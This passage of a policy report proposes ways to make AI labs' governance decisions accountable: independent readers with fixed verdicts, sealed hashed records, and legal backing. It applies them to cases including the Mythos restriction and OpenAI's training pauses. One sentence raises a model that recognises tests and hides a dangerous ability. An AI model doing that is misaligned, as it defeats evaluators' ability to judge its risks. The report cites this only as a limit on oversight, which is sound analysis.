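The cover sheet has a precedent in Judge Stephen Smith's proposal to attach a public page to every secret surveillance order in American courts, described in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). The page would state the kind of data searched, the suspected crimes, the reason for secrecy and its duration. Smith had noticed that courts often forgot to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy became permanent. The custodian is meant to prevent this. *Who Can Say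 No?* has a good rule for the cover sheet: "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record."

Each additional reader of a file raises the chance that it leaks to a rival. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten readers and about 40% with fifty. These numbers are invented, but the growing risk is a reason to show the details of a training method to only a handful of people and the minutes of a meeting to a somewhat larger group.

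Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that labs might examine their own governance less closely if they had to publish what they found. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation, but then the public depends on the reviewer to hold the lab accountable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability, in which someone must be able to see what an organisation did, demand a justification, and impose consequences. A reviewer working under contract can usually do only the first two.

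### An independent reader with a fixed verdict

A lab might let an outsider read everything on the condition that they publish almost none of it. This design is original to this report, though it borrows from proposals for auditing.

1. The lab publishes its stated reason for a decision.
2. An independent reader, whom the lab did not choose, gets the minutes, messages, test results and forecasts, and can interview staff.
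3. By a fixed date, the reader publishes one of three verdicts: the stated reason matches the record, it doesn't match, or the record is too thin to tell.
4. The lab can correct factual mistakes beforehand but can't edit or delay the verdict. If it cuts off access, the reader publishes that instead.

A choice among three verdicts carries less than 1.6 bits of information, too little for a rival to learn a training method from it. Asking many narrower questions would be more dangerous, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The reader should therefore answer one broad question per decision.

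Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, as this reader would, but also to publish their conclusions and reasoning. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level. An incomplete file could therefore mislead a reader today, so the reader must be free to say that a record is too incomplete to judge without seeming to have failed.

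*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a different independent body, a board, possibly staffed by outside experts, that would make the final decision on whether a lab may use a model internally. Its members would know the reasons for their decisions better than anyone, which is why someone else should certify those reasons.

Cryptography can replace the human reader for some questions. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a secret record satisfies a rule without revealing the record. A lab might prove that two officers had approved a restart before training resumed. But such a proof needs a rule that a computer can check, and nobody has one for establishing whether fear of misuse determined a lab's decision.

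The lab might also capture the reader. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's stated reason is true. Leaving aside the third verdict, an honest reader would declare a match 95% of the time if the reason were true and 10% if it were false. A captured reader would always declare a match.

| Chance that the lab has captured the reader | Belief after "matches" | Belief after "doesn't match" |
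|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% |
| One in five | 77% | 5% |
| One in two | 64% | 5% |

If people suspect that a reader has been captured by the lab, a verdict in the lab's favour becomes much less useful. A verdict against the lab is still as convincing as before, because a captured reader would never give one. A lab with an honest reason for its decision should therefore want a reader whom its critics trust.

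OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, notes that the labs fund it and modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator. The labs' body has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that regulator, so it would be a poor choice to appoint the reader. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors that would also suit a reader: disclosing financial ties, standard terms so that labs can't shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction, and an official body to audit the auditors.

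Even an honest reader with a complete file can certify only that leaders acted on the evidence they had. Rost argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but much less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. If a lab released a model that had hidden a dangerous ability during testing, the lab's stated reason could match the record even though the test results in the record were wrong.

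### A sealed record

Sealing a record prevents people from rewriting it unnoticed once a dispute has started, without revealing its contents when it is sealed. The seal relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good hash or to find two files with the same one. The method is old, but applying it to labs' governance decisions is this report's own proposal.

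1. On the day of the decision, the lab puts the relevant documents into one file.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the file.
3. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes the hash somewhere it can't later edit, such as a regulator's website or a newspaper.
4. It keeps the file and the number secret, and gives a copy of both to a custodian.
5. On a date fixed in advance, it publishes the file and the number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the original.

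Cryptographers call this a commitment. *SOBA* (2011) uses one in a method for auditing elections, where an official publishes

y = H(b, u).

Here b is the number that identifies a ballot, u is the secret random number, H is the hash function and y is the published result. According to *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024), a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the contents before the opening, and binding, so that the sender can't change the contents after making the commitment.

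The random number stops outsiders from working out the file's contents by guessing. Suppose a lab sealed a file that contained only the words "safety was decisive" or "safety was not decisive". Without the random number, a rival could hash both sentences and see which result matched the lab's hash. Adding the random number means the rival would also have to guess it, and it may be 70 or more digits long.

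Binding exposes later changes. Suppose a lab seals its March forecast of computing capacity, and in October an executive edits the forecast to make it seem that the lab had plenty of computers. The edited file produces a different hash. To hide the change, the executive would need to find another file and number that produce the original hash, which is not feasible.

But the program hashes whatever the lab gives it. If the executive left the forecast out of the file in March, the file would still match its hash when it was opened two years later. If the directors spoke frankly by telephone and then wrote polished minutes, the hash would show only that the minutes existed that day. Frankle and colleagues make the same point about their system for secret court orders, saying that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events.

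Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of reports on flaws Mythos had found, and promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers. They warned that a hash doesn't prove anything about the contents of a file, and that the files "could be empty". Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of these hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. It shows a little more about each flaw at each stage of disclosure.

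Two rules for sealing governance decisions follow from the ledger. First, withdrawn entries should stay visible, as they do in the ledger, which guards against a lab sealing two contradictory accounts and opening only the convenient one. Second, someone outside the lab should record the date of each entry. The ledger offers weaker protection here, because its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. That may not matter much for a software flaw, but in a dispute over motives it would matter a great deal whether a document existed before the argument started.

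The Mythos claims also show how much later disclosure can settle. In a headline, Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos and other Claude models and confirmed that 94.2% were real. That largely answers the complaint about the small sample, though not every real flaw is severe. The reviews don't establish why Anthropic held the model back, since an accurate warning can also be good advertising.

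If the lab blacks out a witness's name before opening a sealed file, the file no longer matches its hash. The lab can avoid this by hashing each section separately, with its own random number, and opening only some sections on the agreed date. Readers would still see that the unopened sections existed.

A sealed record may also worry the lab's lawyers, because any future plaintiff can see from the published hash that a file exists and ask for it. They may advise leaving out anything candid. Sealing documents that staff produce anyway, such as training logs, capacity forecasts and the order to stop a run, reduces this problem, and months of training logs are much harder to fake than a page of minutes.

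A lab could openly publish the hash of any document that is already public. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced the text of a framework or a related document at the same web address or under the same version label, without giving it a new identifier. If the developer had published a hash of the first version, anyone could have detected the replacement.

### How the designs would have worked in three cases

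The table applies each design to Altman's dismissal, the restriction of Mythos and OpenAI's two training pauses. It assumes that the lab followed the procedure honestly, the independent reader took two months, and sealed files opened after two years.

| Design | When outsiders would have learned something | Altman firing | Mythos restriction | OpenAI's pauses | Secret most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
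| Statement of reasons | Within a week | Whether false information about safety was part of the case, and whether it was decisive | Whether Anthropic would have restricted the model even with enough computers | Whether OpenAI would have stopped a run that worried nobody | Computing capacity; a failing run |
| Right to object | Within a week | Whether any director objected, before or after the vote | Whether safety staff wanted tighter or looser access | Whether staff had asked for an earlier pause | Objectors' names |
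| Written report | By early April 2024 for the firing | Whether investigators found that Altman had misled the board | Nothing, without an investigation of leaders | Nothing, without an investigation of leaders | Witnesses' names; legal advice |
| Tiered disclosure | Summary within a week; details for reviewers within a month | The type of complaint; reviewers would see the episodes | That a capacity forecast existed; reviewers would see it | Which runs stopped; reviewers would see the training logs | Anything a reviewer leaked |
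| Independent reader | After about two months | Whether the directors' evidence matched "not consistently candid" | Whether fear of misuse matched the dated records | Whether the safety explanation matched the logs and messages | Very little from the verdict; the whole file if the reader leaked |
| Sealed record | Hash the same day; file after two years | Sutskever's memo and the directors' notes, in November 2025 | Capacity forecasts and plans for filters, in April 2028 | Training logs and stop orders, in August and September 2028 | Methods still valuable to rivals after two years |

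The statement, the objections and the cover sheet would have informed the public soonest. But to inform OpenAI's staff and investors in time, the board would have had to publish at once, because Altman was back within a week. It would also have had to describe its evidence, which was largely unchecked, and writing that down might have persuaded the directors to hold a proper inquiry first. If Altman had heard about the inquiry, they might have lost their chance to act.

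Over the following months, the written report would have helped most, because it would have made public a finding on Altman's candour about two years before a jury heard Murati's testimony. The sealed record would have been slower, opening a month after Sutskever's deposition, but it would have supplied his memo as it stood on the day, without anyone having to sue.

For Mythos, the statement would have been the most useful, especially if it had named the condition for a wider release. Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws it had fixed, but that commitment didn't cover its computing capacity, which was what the sceptics cared about. If Anthropic had to say whether having enough computers would have changed its decision, only a "yes" would reveal a shortage. A sealed forecast would then have let people check the answer in 2028,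 when the company's capacity in April 2026 would probably matter little to competitors.

An independent reader would be most useful for judging OpenAI's pauses. A reader who understood training could check the logs for a failing run and, for the September pause, publish a verdict by the end of November without releasing the logs, which might help a rival even after two years. It would be harder to rule out that OpenAI paused partly to keep worried researchers from leaving, because the same people could have discussed safety and retention in the same messages.

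Some of the designs also make up for each other's weaknesses. A statement made at the time gives the reader a definite claim to test. A seal prevents the lab from changing the file to make itself look better before the reader sees it, and the reader can ask staff whether the file left anything out. If a lab adopted only the sealed record, the public would have nothing but a string of characters for two years.

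### What needs a law

A lab could start on most of this without asking anyone, but contracts and laws would make the promises harder to abandon.

| Design | What a lab could do at once | What a contract could add | What would need a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Publish its list of decisions and answer the questions | A duty in an executive's contract to supply the answers | Protection from defamation suits for statements made in good faith |
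| Right to object | Create the form and publish the number of objections | Permission for staff to speak to reviewers despite confidentiality clauses | Protection from retaliation when the objection alleges nothing illegal |
| Written report | Pass a board resolution requiring one | Terms that oblige the investigators to write both versions | A duty on boards that would rather not have one |
| Tiered disclosure | Publish the cover sheet | Confidentiality terms for vetted reviewers | A regulator's power to demand the details, and an exemption from public records requests |
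| Independent reader | Invite nominations from outside bodies | Full access, a fixed term, and no veto over the verdict | Appointment by someone other than the lab, and penalties for obstruction |
| Sealed record | Publish hashes of its own files | A custodian who must open the file on the agreed date | A compulsory opening date for every lab |

The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a lab and its reader could end an awkward arrangement without the public having a say. Giving a third party the right to enforce the contract would help. For instance, the custodian of a sealed record could hold instructions that the lab can't cancel alone.

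OpenAI has an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, who can take disputes over it to court. The company could promise in the memorandum to publish statements of reasons and to accept an independent reader. The attorney general would have to agree to the new terms, but no new law would be needed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no comparable agreement, so an equally firm promise from them would probably have to wait for a statute.
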